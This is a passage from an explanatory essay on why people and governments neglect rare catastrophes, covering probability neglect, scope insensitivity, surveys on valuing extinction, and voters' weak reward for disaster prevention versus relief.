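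The formula's predictions get worse as the risk gets smaller. Slovic and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips in the United States ended in a fatal accident. With g at 0.69, people would treat this as a risk of about 1 in 33,000, which is more than 100 times too high, and readily wear seat belts. But only about 11% of American drivers wore them at the time, according to an estimate quoted in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials* (Schwalm and Slovic, 1982). The formula also fails to predict what players did in the farm game. It overweights the 0.2% hazard nearly sevenfold and the 25% hazard by less than a fifth, yet far more players insured against the 25% hazard.

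A better description would have two steps. People first decide, perhaps without noticing, whether a risk deserves any thought. If they decide it does, they may exaggerate it roughly as the formula describes. Otherwise, they give it zero weight. Averaging the two groups can be very misleading. If about three in four people ignored a 1% risk and the rest gave it a weight of 0.04, the average weight would be about 0.01. The public would look perfectly calibrated, even though everyone had either ignored the risk or given it four times the right weight.

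The gap between described and experienced risks probably adds to the conflict, since researchers built prospect theory mostly on choices with stated odds.

### Restating risks over longer periods

If people ignore a risk because its probability looks too small, stating the risk over a longer period might help. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 0.0027% chance of flooding on a given day and a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Only the 30-year figure is likely to worry the owner.

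Slovic and colleagues tested whether people would be more willing to wear seat belts if they saw the risk of driving over a lifetime rather than on a single trip. The chance of a fatal accident on any one trip is 1 in 3.5 million, which is hardly worth thinking about. But they estimated that Americans made about 40,000 car trips in 50 years of driving, which gave them about a 1% chance of dying in an accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. The researchers showed 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often, while 10% of the others expected any change. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the single-trip group.

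These differences probably overstate the effect of the numbers. The researchers also told the single-trip group that seat belts were "just not necessary" and the lifetime group that they were "quite important", so some participants may have been following that advice.

A fair comparison must also measure a risk and the burden of avoiding it over the same period. Suppose that fastening a seat belt takes five seconds and halves the chance of being killed, and that a typical victim loses 30 years of life. Over 40,000 trips, a driver spends about 56 hours fastening belts and gains about 1,500 hours of expected life. On a single trip, she spends five seconds and gains a little over two minutes. The ratio of time gained to time spent is the same, so the belt is worth wearing either way. In this case the longer period corrects a mistake, but a campaigner who lengthened the period for the risk and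 not for the burden could make almost any precaution look worthwhile.

Schwalm and Slovic then put the lifetime figures into radio and television announcements and tested them on 285 people in eight groups. Among those who received both the radio and television versions, 31% later reported wearing seat belts more often, compared with 6% of those who received no message. However, 14% of people who saw a drunk-driving announcement that didn't mention seat belts also reported wearing them more often. That was the same share as in one of the two groups that heard the lifetime figures on the radio, and higher than in the other. The researchers also observed people's seat-belt use, which rose sharply during the experiment. They couldn't attribute the rise to any particular message and suspected that the experiment itself had caused it.

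Later work on this method, now called broad bracketing, is more encouraging, at least in the laboratory. In six high-stakes experiments, Chaudhry and colleagues tested a simple version, which gives people a single figure for the chance of at least one loss over a longer period. They had reason to expect the effect to wear off, because people often stop paying attention to stated odds once they have experience of their own. But the effect stayed the same size when people chose repeatedly and saw the results. Perhaps the method works better for insurance than for seat belts because a homeowner chooses about once a year, while a driver has to remember several times a day.

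Stating a risk over a very long period is less effective than the larger number would suggest. Chaudhry and colleagues found that people respond strongly to the size of the cumulative probability, but become less sensitive to it as the period gets longer. This is partly sensible, since a 26% chance over 200 years is only about 0.15% a year. But it limits how much the method can help with rare catastrophes, whose probabilities researchers often already state per century. The 17% risk that Shulman and Thornley use for the next hundred years would be about 0.19% a year if it were constant. Someone who dismisses 0.19% might take 17% seriously, or might object that they won't be alive for most of the century. If a danger is concentrated in a few years, as some people expect of advanced AI, using a longer period adds little to the probability.

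Officials see car accidents differently from motorists because officials deal with a whole population. A seat belt is very unlikely to help on a given trip, but wider use will certainly save many lives. Slovic and colleagues thought this explained much of the frustration between officials and motorists, each of whom had a point. Officials lose this advantage with a global catastrophe because they have only one world to look after, so a successful precaution will usually look as useless to them as a seat belt does after a safe trip.

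### When a danger feels real

Probability neglect can't explain why people ignore a particular catastrophe unless something else explains why it doesn't feel real to them. Otherwise the theory can fit any reaction, because alarm can be taken as evidence that the danger was vivid and calm as evidence that it fell below people's threshold. To make predictions with the theory, a researcher needs to measure how real the danger feels separately from how concerned people are.

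One way to do this would be to measure perceived probability, since a threshold should only matter for people who think the risk is tiny. Someone who tells a pollster that an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance, and then does nothing about it, is not discarding a small probability. About half the players in the farm game insured at 10%. But someone who gives the pollster that number may still feel little about the risk. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) draws on several fields of psychology to argue that emotional reactions to risks often diverge from people's own assessments of them.

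It is also unclear how to make a danger feel real. Sunstein thinks a vivid example will get the public's attention far more effectively than statistics. Slovic and colleagues expect lurid descriptions to fail unless they also make the event seem more likely, and point out that such appeals had not persuaded motorists to wear seat belts. They quote a review in which Higbee suggested that frightening people can backfire because worse consequences may seem less believable. People can accept that not brushing their teeth will give them cavities, but not that it will make them go blind. If Higbee is right, a warning that AI could kill everyone may persuade fewer people than one about a milder harm.

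Both views could be right about different people. A motorist who sees a film of a crash can weigh it against thousands of safe journeys, but most people have no comparable experience of nuclear reactors. The public's experience of AI is somewhere in between. Someone who uses a chatbot every day without coming to harm may feel as safe as the motorist, even if the warnings are about much more capable systems.

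The two-step account predicts that most people will be either very worried about an unlikely catastrophe or hardly worried at all, though this could also happen because people trust different experts. A better test would vary the probability people are told. Cutting it to a tenth should barely reassure those who are already frightened, and restating it as a lifetime risk should mainly affect those who had dismissed it. If moderate probabilities produced moderate concern in nearly everyone, probability neglect would poorly explain the public's response to that danger.

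## Concern that does not grow with the number of deaths

People can be as careless about the size of a harm as about its probability. The best-known evidence comes from a survey that Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta what their households would pay for wire nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl were dying. About a third read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a third read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

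Economists and psychologists call this scope insensitivity. People offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, or 4 cents per bird, and $88 to save 200,000, or less than a twentieth of a cent per bird. Limited budgets explain why people didn't offer $8,000 for the 200,000 birds, but not why they offered almost as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

Kahneman's explanation is that people picture an exhausted bird soaked in oil and offer a sum that matches how they feel about it. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the number of birds hardly affects the sum. Toby Ord thinks something similar happens with nuclear war. People regard any nuclear war as an utter disaster, so they don't distinguish a war between countries with a handful of weapons from one between countries with thousands.

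A second survey by Desvousges and colleagues, of 1,607 people, also suggests that the sums people offer don't reflect how much damage would be prevented. Some people named a price for a programme to limit the damage from small oil spills, and others for one that covered all spills. The average offer was higher for small spills alone. When the researchers proposed a price instead of asking for one, 34% of people agreed to pay $1,000, though only 3% of those who named their own price had offered that much. Most respondents probably had no settled value in mind before they answered.

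### How much concern should grow

Exxon paid for this research after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The company expected governments to use similar surveys to claim damages, so it stood to gain if the surveys looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, a member of the research team, later wrote that Exxon had not pressured the team. Desvousges wrote that he had expected the bird survey to pass the test.

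A better objection, which Boyle raises, is that each person saw only one number, whereas shoppers can usually compare a small packet with a large one. Economists have since moved towards surveys in which people choose between options with different amounts of harm, and Boyle cites one comparison in which this made people's answers depend more on the amount. He adds that it is still hard to establish whether people offer more when the harm is greater.

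However, people can show some sensitivity to scope in a survey and still be far less sensitive than they should be. In some surveys, the amount people offered to pay has risen with the logarithm of the quantity, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of dollars. Someone who valued lives this way would pay as much extra to save 1,000 people instead of one as to save a billion instead of a million.

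If concern is proportional to the number of deaths raised to some power, k, then k measures sensitivity. When k is 1, twice as many deaths cause twice as much concern, and when k is 0, the number makes no difference. The bird offers imply a k of only about 0.02. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes an experiment in which people chose between road-safety scenarios that varied in how often accidents happened and how many people died. The estimate of k was 0.84, so 100 deaths in one accident counted about as much as 48 separate deaths.

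These people could compare the numbers, so the result gives Boyle's objection some support, though people may also think more carefully about human deaths than about birds. But even with an exponent of 0.84, concern would fall far short of the number of deaths if the same pattern held for catastrophes. A billion deaths would seem only about 110,000 times as bad as a thousand, although the number of deaths is a million times as large. That extrapolation deserves little trust, because the road scenarios involved only one to six deaths a year.

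### Mass numbing and single victims

The mass numbing that Wiener describes resembles the way people perceive light or sound. Adding a second candle to a dark room makes an obvious difference, but adding a hundred-and-first is hardly noticeable. In 1997, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues applied this principle to saving lives. According to Rheinberger and Treich's summary of the study, people became largely insensitive to the number of lives saved as the number at risk increased. For example, rescuing 1,000 people might seem a major achievement if 2,000 were in danger, but a minor one if 100,000 were.

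Rheinberger and Treich mention two possible reasons why concern does not grow with the number of deaths. People may be unable to feel the loss of a large number of lives, or they may find helping less satisfying when they know how many others they can't save. The second reason would affect prevention even when people understand the numbers, because a measure that slightly reduces an enormous danger leaves most of it in place.

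Many psychologists have also argued that people feel more sympathy for a single identified person than for a statistic. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported that teaching donors about this discrepancy made them give less to identifiable victims but no more to statistical ones.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, could not reproduce the basic effect. FORRT's atlas of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat *Sympathy and callousness*, and as a failed one. Whether the victim was identifiable explained essentially none of the variation in people's responses, with a confidence interval reaching at most 0.3%.

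The wider literature looks weak too. In a signed review of another paper, Feldman describes an earlier analysis in which Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments. The average correlation was 0.05, and the three studies with the greatest statistical power found almost nothing. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and the average fell to 0.002. The data were about 15 times more probable if the effect did not exist than if it did. Feldman was summarising his own team's work, but the near-zero results in the largest studies do not depend on the reanalysis.

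The failed replication undermines a popular remedy for scope insensitivity, which is to tell one person's story to make people care about a million. It also makes the 2007 finding about teaching donors hard to interpret, since there may have been no extra sympathy for the teaching to remove. It doesn't refute scope insensitivity itself. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* distinguishes whether people know who a victim is from how many victims there are, and the bird survey concerned only the number.

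### Whether people want extra weight on catastrophes

Some people think governments should give extra weight to deaths that happen together, rather than going by expected loss alone. Sunstein imagines three environmental problems. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the last will certainly kill 200. The expected loss is 200 lives in each case, but Sunstein would give priority to the first. He argues that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

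The public mostly seems to disagree. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred the risk that concentrated deaths in fewer, larger events. They preferred to avoid such a risk in three, and the other three results were mixed. For one of the 13 results, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident would be worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents would be.

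One of the three exceptions involved nuclear accidents, which people tend to dread. Another involved a sample of 22 senior French officials, who strongly preferred to avoid large accidents. But they were responsible for local safety and may have had more to consider than the number of deaths.

People may accept the risk of large accidents for reasons other than numbness. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders susceptible to a fatal disease. They could give everyone a weak dose, leaving each islander with a 10% chance of dying, or give 50 islanders a double dose and the rest nothing, leaving half with a 5% chance and half with a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths was ten either way. All but one of the participants chose equal doses, even though this made an unusually high or low death toll slightly more likely. Their choices matched their views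 on fairness almost perfectly, so they seem to have accepted a little more risk of mass death because they didn't want to leave anyone without serum.

Most of these surveys were about events with fewer than 1,000 deaths. Rheinberger and Treich use a definition of catastrophe that depends only on how deaths are distributed, so it does not distinguish between a disaster that a society could recover from and one that it could not.

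### Parfit's comparison

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He took it for granted that peace is best and that killing everyone is worst, and asked which is the greater loss, going from peace to 99% dead or from 99% dead to everyone dead. The first step involves 99 times as many deaths, and Parfit expected most people to consider it the greater loss. He thought the second was greater because he cared most about the future that extinction would destroy, as Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk*.

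Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and peace with "no catastrophe" because the word "peace" has pleasant associations. They also reduced the deaths in the smaller catastrophe from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

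The researchers recruited 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and assigned each to one of five versions of the question. One was the basic version. In another, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in a third it made people sterile without killing them. A fourth added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. In the last, survivors would have a very long and happy future without war, crime or sadness. Separate groups of 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause saw only the basic and happy-future versions.

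The table shows the share of participants who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the bigger difference. It leaves out those who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
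| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, but their answers to the basic version needn't involve scope insensitivity. A catastrophe that kills 80% of people causes four times as many deaths as going from there to extinction. Someone who counted deaths accurately and ignored everything else would therefore give the same answer as someone whose concern stopped growing after the first billion deaths.

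Schubert and colleagues included the zebra and sterility cases because they expected people to think less about immediate victims in them. The results mostly fit this explanation, although the American result for sterility could have been due to chance. If people focus on victims because they feel strongly for them, a lack of feeling isn't the problem. They may feel so much for the billions who die that they don't think about what else is lost when the last survivors die.

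The version describing a happy future made the most difference, but it also described a longer future and mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. That loss might have moved even someone who gave no weight to future people.

### Oversight or moral view

If people change their answer once they consider the future, then overlooking it was a mistake by their own standards. With the reminder, the share of people who thought the step to extinction was the greater difference rose by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States, so perhaps a quarter of people had overlooked something that mattered to them. The true share may be smaller, because some participants may have just given the answer they thought the reminder was meant to prompt. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to choose the step to extinction.

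But even after reading the reminder, half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans still thought the first 80% of deaths mattered more. Forgetfulness is unlikely to explain this. They may believe that people who are never born lose nothing, so extinction harms only those who die. Philosophers disagree about this. When Schubert and colleagues asked another sample of 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale.

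Others may doubt that the future will be so good. On average, the same Americans expected it to be only slightly better than the present. Those who expected a better future tended to rate extinction as worse, with a correlation of 0.51, which is quite strong for a survey. This suggests that many people care about what happens after their deaths but expect less of the future than the philosophers do.

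Schubert and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives, over a million times the present population. If he is right, and if the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would rebuild, the step to extinction is the greater loss for anyone who gives a future life even a millionth of the weight of a present one. This makes the majority's answer look extreme, but the argument depends heavily on one speculative number. Someone who thinks humanity will probably die out within a few centuries anyway could value future people quite highly and still agree with the majority.

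The moral disagreement can't fully justify low spending on prevention, because the calculations by Shulman and Thornley and by Jones mostly support spending large sums even without counting future generations. Those generations can't vote, so they depend on living people to consider their interests.

### How likely extinction would have to be

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans and 40% among 143 people in China. Their median estimates of the actual chance were 5% and 15%, too high for most of them to have dismissed the danger as negligible. On the American figures, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 400 million lives,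 but preventing extinction would become the top priority only at an expected loss of about 2.5 billion.

In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They said how likely this risk would have to be to become the highest priority, then answered the same question about human extinction. The comparison should have made the much greater scale of extinction obvious, and it lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

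That threshold is still very high. A 0.012% chance of losing all 8.2 billion people has the same expected deaths as the certain loss of a city of a million. If expected deaths were all that mattered, anyone who would put a doomed city first should do the same for a 0.012% chance of extinction. The median threshold was nearly 800 times higher, even straight after people had thought about the city. Some of this gap may be due to the question, since few people would think to answer in hundredths of a percent. People may also reasonably question whether spending would reduce the risk.

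But lowering the threshold didn't change people's priorities. Coleman and colleagues asked participants how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five current issues, such as healthcare and homelessness. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers meant favouring extinction prevention, the average was 0.54 for those who hadn't considered the city and 0.64 for those who had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

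The answers also depended on whether the question mentioned other issues. Of the 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority when asked about it alone. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. A poll that asks about a catastrophe in isolation can therefore make it look like a much higher priority than it is.

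Teaching people to combine probability with scale didn't make them more willing to put extinction ahead of other issues, so not knowing how to do this is probably not the only problem. In a study of another 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues gave some a 10 to 15 minute course on multiplying the two, and most of them passed the practice questions. Their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those who hadn't taken the course, so the course increased the share who thought extinction wasn't likely enough to come first, from 61% to 77%.

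## Short political terms and the small reward for prevention

Even a leader who takes a rare catastrophe seriously may have little to gain from preventing it. Suppose a coastal city has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $10 billion of damage. A sea wall would prevent all of the damage, cost $1 billion and last 50 years. Ignoring interest, the wall would save an expected $5 billion over its lifetime (50 × 1% × $10 billion). But a mayor in office for four years has only about a 4% chance of facing the flood. Even if the wall were ready on her first day, it would save an expected $400 million during her term, so a mayor who counted only those four years would decide it wasn't worth $1 billion.

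Flood walls take years to build, so residents would pay while the politician who approved the wall is in office and benefit under someone else. If the flood came and the wall held, they would see only a bad storm that did no harm.

The same problem affects safety rules. Karagul argues in *Short-Sighted Demands, Long-Term Consequences* that Turkish politicians' incentives to uphold disaster preparedness rules differed from place to place. The effects of these incentives were mostly hidden until the 2023 earthquake.

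The length of a political term may matter less than whether voters reward prevention at all. Even a mayor who served for 40 years would have about a two in three chance of never facing the flood. Parties also outlast their leaders, which gives them some reason to look further ahead.

### Votes for relief and for preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in over 3,000 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and planning for hurricanes. They checked whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, after allowing for national swings and the party's previous result in the county.

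Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Federal disaster spending was about as lopsided as these incentives suggest. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year. Relief grew from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly about terrorism. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that spending shifted partly because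 critics of the agency's work after major disasters had focused on its failures to help victims.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. The extra spending came to $6.7 million and the damage prevented came to $49.4 million, out of an average of $47 billion, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage. The benefits continue in later cycles but shrink as flood defences wear out. Including these later benefits, and allowing for interest, a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15.

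The standard error implies a wide 95% range for the first figure, roughly $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The figure is also an average, and governments probably do the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would prevent less damage than the last one did.

The paper's test results don't fit ordinary impatience very well, despite its title. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters weren't simply forgetting the earlier payments. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within a single presidential term, which makes it unlikely that the main problem was voters crediting the wrong president. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones.

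Voters rewarded relief spending when the money went directly to individuals. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. So voters may have been rewarding direct payments more than relief itself. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness if it were paid to them directly. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to prevent an engineered pandemic, because prevention benefits everyone at once and nobody receives a payment.

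In the late 1990s, Project Impact tried to make preparedness visible by giving 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involving local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9% higher in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because they couldn't rule out other differences between the counties. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where the programme reportedly helped to limit the damage.

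### What voters say they want

Voters may fail to reward preparedness because they don't want it, or because they want it but don't know when they are getting it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue for the second explanation. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with low trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey mentioned prevention, 30% of respondents had brought it up in their own words, about as many as brought up relief, so they weren't just agreeing with an option that sounded virtuous.

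The survey also asked people whether they would re-elect an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

But the respondents knew what the governor had done, and real voters often don't. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while few reporters cover a levee in good repair. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the county data show no reward for prevention. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. If so, politicians may not publicise prevention because they think nobody wants it, so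 voters don't hear about it and can't reward it.

Ballot measures avoid this problem because they put the question directly to voters. Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums on natural disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the usual rate. In 2006 Californians also approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64% of the vote. Healy and Malhotra took this as a sign that a highly visible disaster could briefly make voters care, since Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans the year before. Gilens and colleagues count it as evidence that support for prevention is real, and both interpretations could be right.

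In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials are wrong to expect that voters won't reward prevention or will even punish it. This claim seems too strong for evidence that comes mostly from surveys and a hypothetical governor. Voters may still not reward an official who quietly spends money on prevention. Short does add that officials need to explain the spending to voters, avoid waste and get support from both parties.

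Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Among those given no further information, the median allocation to preparedness was 48%. Bechtel and Mannino see this as limited support, whereas Gilens and colleagues think it shows the opposite. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government gave preparedness a far smaller share, around 3%, spending about 30 times as much on relief.

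Some participants first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparedness only from about $44 million to just under $50 million, so not knowing that prevention works can't explain much of the gap between 3% and 48%.

Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had been through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else, whether disaster experience was measured by people's own reports or by county records of damage and injuries. The availability explanation does not easily account for this. A flood may convince people that another is likely without changing how they want the government to respond. More patient people wanted somewhat more preparedness, so impatience probably plays some part.

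### Distrust of promised benefits

People can also undervalue distant benefits because they doubt the benefits will arrive. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future*, found that Americans gave less weight to a policy's delayed benefits, but mostly because of this kind of doubt. They found little evidence of impatience.

*Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) describes an experiment on Social Security, the American public pension scheme. Participants considered a reform that would modestly raise taxes and trim benefits now to avoid much bigger tax rises and cuts later. Some read that the scheme would otherwise run short of money in five years, and others in 40 years. Support was nearly 20% higher in the five-year group. However, the timing mattered only to people with little trust in government. It also mattered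 less when participants were reassured that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping".

Even a perfectly patient person could easily respond this way. If there is a 10% chance every four years that a new government will abandon the reform, the reform has about an 88% chance of lasting five years but only a 35% chance of lasting 40.

Jacobs and Matthews found in later studies that people were more willing to pay higher taxes for things like education when the law reserved the money for that purpose in a trust fund. A similar fund might help with rare catastrophes, but a government would still find it hard to prove that it had kept its promise. Unlike pensioners, who can see whether their pensions arrive, the public can't see whether a programme stopped a pandemic.

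Distrust could even make voters punish prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. The voters are fully rational and are certain that leaders spend too little on prevention. They still re-elect those leaders at very high rates, and would punish any who spent more.

An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose one mayor in five is corrupt and always builds a sea wall, because the contractor pays her a bribe. Honest mayors build one only when a report says it is necessary, which happens 30% of the time, but voters can't check the report. Of every 100 mayors, 20 corrupt ones and 24 honest ones will build. A voter who sees a wall going up should therefore think there is about a 45% chance the mayor is corrupt. A randomly chosen challenger has only a 20% chance of being corrupt, so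 the voter has good reason to prefer the challenger.

Honest mayors who want to stay in office will then build less often, which makes building a stronger sign of corruption. If honest mayors build only 10% of the time, about 71% of the mayors who build are corrupt. Voters can therefore be right to distrust a mayor who builds walls, even if they know the city needs more of them.

The survey by Gilens and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that voters think like this. Their respondents didn't find the risk of corruption a particularly good reason to prefer relief, and the imaginary governor gained support by spending more on prevention. But the researchers simply told them that the governor had spent the money on prevention, which left less room for suspicion than a real contract would. Suspicion may also matter more when voters can't easily inspect the result, as with a laboratory that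 monitors viruses, than when they can, as with a hospital.

### Pandemics before and after Covid-19

Natural disasters are an imperfect guide to rare catastrophes, because most places have one every few years. In 95% of the cases Healy and Malhotra examined, at least one event had done $50,000 or more of damage in the county in the three years before the election. Covid-19 is a better test, because before 2020 few living people had experienced a pandemic on that scale.

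In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that the world was not ready for a fast-spreading respiratory pandemic. Covid-19 began to spread a few months later. Early in the pandemic, Malhotra wrote in Good Authority that the United States had too few hospital beds, masks and medical devices, and that the National Security Council's global health security team had disbanded in 2018. But public health spending had been low for a long time, so no single administration was to blame for it. He thought politicians' incentives explained much of the problem, since voters had not rewarded presidents for preparing for other disasters.

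This fits the theory, but Malhotra also compares the United States with South Korea, which had tested hundreds of thousands of people while the United States was struggling to test on a large scale. South Korean presidents are limited to one five-year term, so if short terms were the main problem, South Korea should have been badly prepared too. A better explanation may be that South Korea had suffered an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. Governments can learn from an outbreak even if, as Bechtel and Mannino found with natural disasters, going through one doesn't change what voters want.

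Malhotra doubted that voters would stay interested in preparedness once the pandemic had left the news. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% ranked protection against hurricanes as their top concern. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because people could name two priorities in the first survey, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

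Public support for disaster spending after Covid-19 faded much less. When Gilens and colleagues repeated part of their survey in 2023, support for spending more on disaster prevention had fallen by 6.6 points out of 100, and support for spending more on relief by 3 points. Respondents still strongly preferred prevention to relief, somewhat more so for public health disasters than for natural ones. In the 2021 survey, even most Trump voters and most people with low trust in government had said, with the benefit of hindsight, that the government should have spent more on preparing for a pandemic like Covid-19.

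Yet public support did not protect the funding. In August 2025 the US health department began to cancel its projects for developing mRNA vaccines, which use the same technology as the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. It said the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, a claim many scientists disputed. Short political terms don't explain this decision well, because the government had already started the projects and chose to stop them for other reasons. Georgia Tech also reported in March 2026 that the federal government had recently cut funding for both disaster prevention and relief. If politicians were mainly seeking the votes that relief brings, we would expect them to have protected its funding.

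### A law on global catastrophes

The US Congress has sometimes acted on rare catastrophes without much public demand. In December 2022 it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency to assess the risk of events that could seriously harm or end human civilisation, and to report to Congress. It also required plans for meeting civilians' basic needs in such a catastrophe. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out the assessment and published it in 2024. The assessment covered asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI.

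The Act counts against the idea that elected politicians never look beyond the next election. It is weaker evidence against the theory that short terms discourage prevention, because an assessment costs very little. It required no noticeable tax and no company had to change what it did. The Act also focused on studying catastrophes and coping with them afterwards, and created no large programme to make them less likely. A package like the one Shulman and Thornley proposed would be a harder test, because it could cost up to $400 billion and would produce little that voters could see.

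## No affected constituency and no one to hold liable

Governments often act on a danger because an organised group demands it, even when most voters pay little attention. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some interests organise and others, often much larger, don't. In a large group, everyone benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so most people leave the work to others.

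Suppose a rule raises the price of sugar, so that 100 million households each pay $20 more a year and ten sugar companies each gain $200 million. A household that fought the rule could save at most $20 a year, and its effort would almost certainly change nothing. A company that spends $5 million on lobbyists is protecting $200 million a year. The companies will organise and the households won't, although the households lose as much in total as the companies gain. Olson thought large groups could still organise by offering members something that outsiders couldn't have, such as the legal help a union gives its members.

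The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this, sorting policies by whether few or many people bear the costs and whether few or many receive the benefits.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Two organised groups fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Those who pay organise and most of those who benefit don't, as with pollution limits for factories |
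| **Many people pay** | Those who benefit organise and hardly anyone objects, as with the sugar rule | Neither side organises much, as with public pensions paid for by a general tax |

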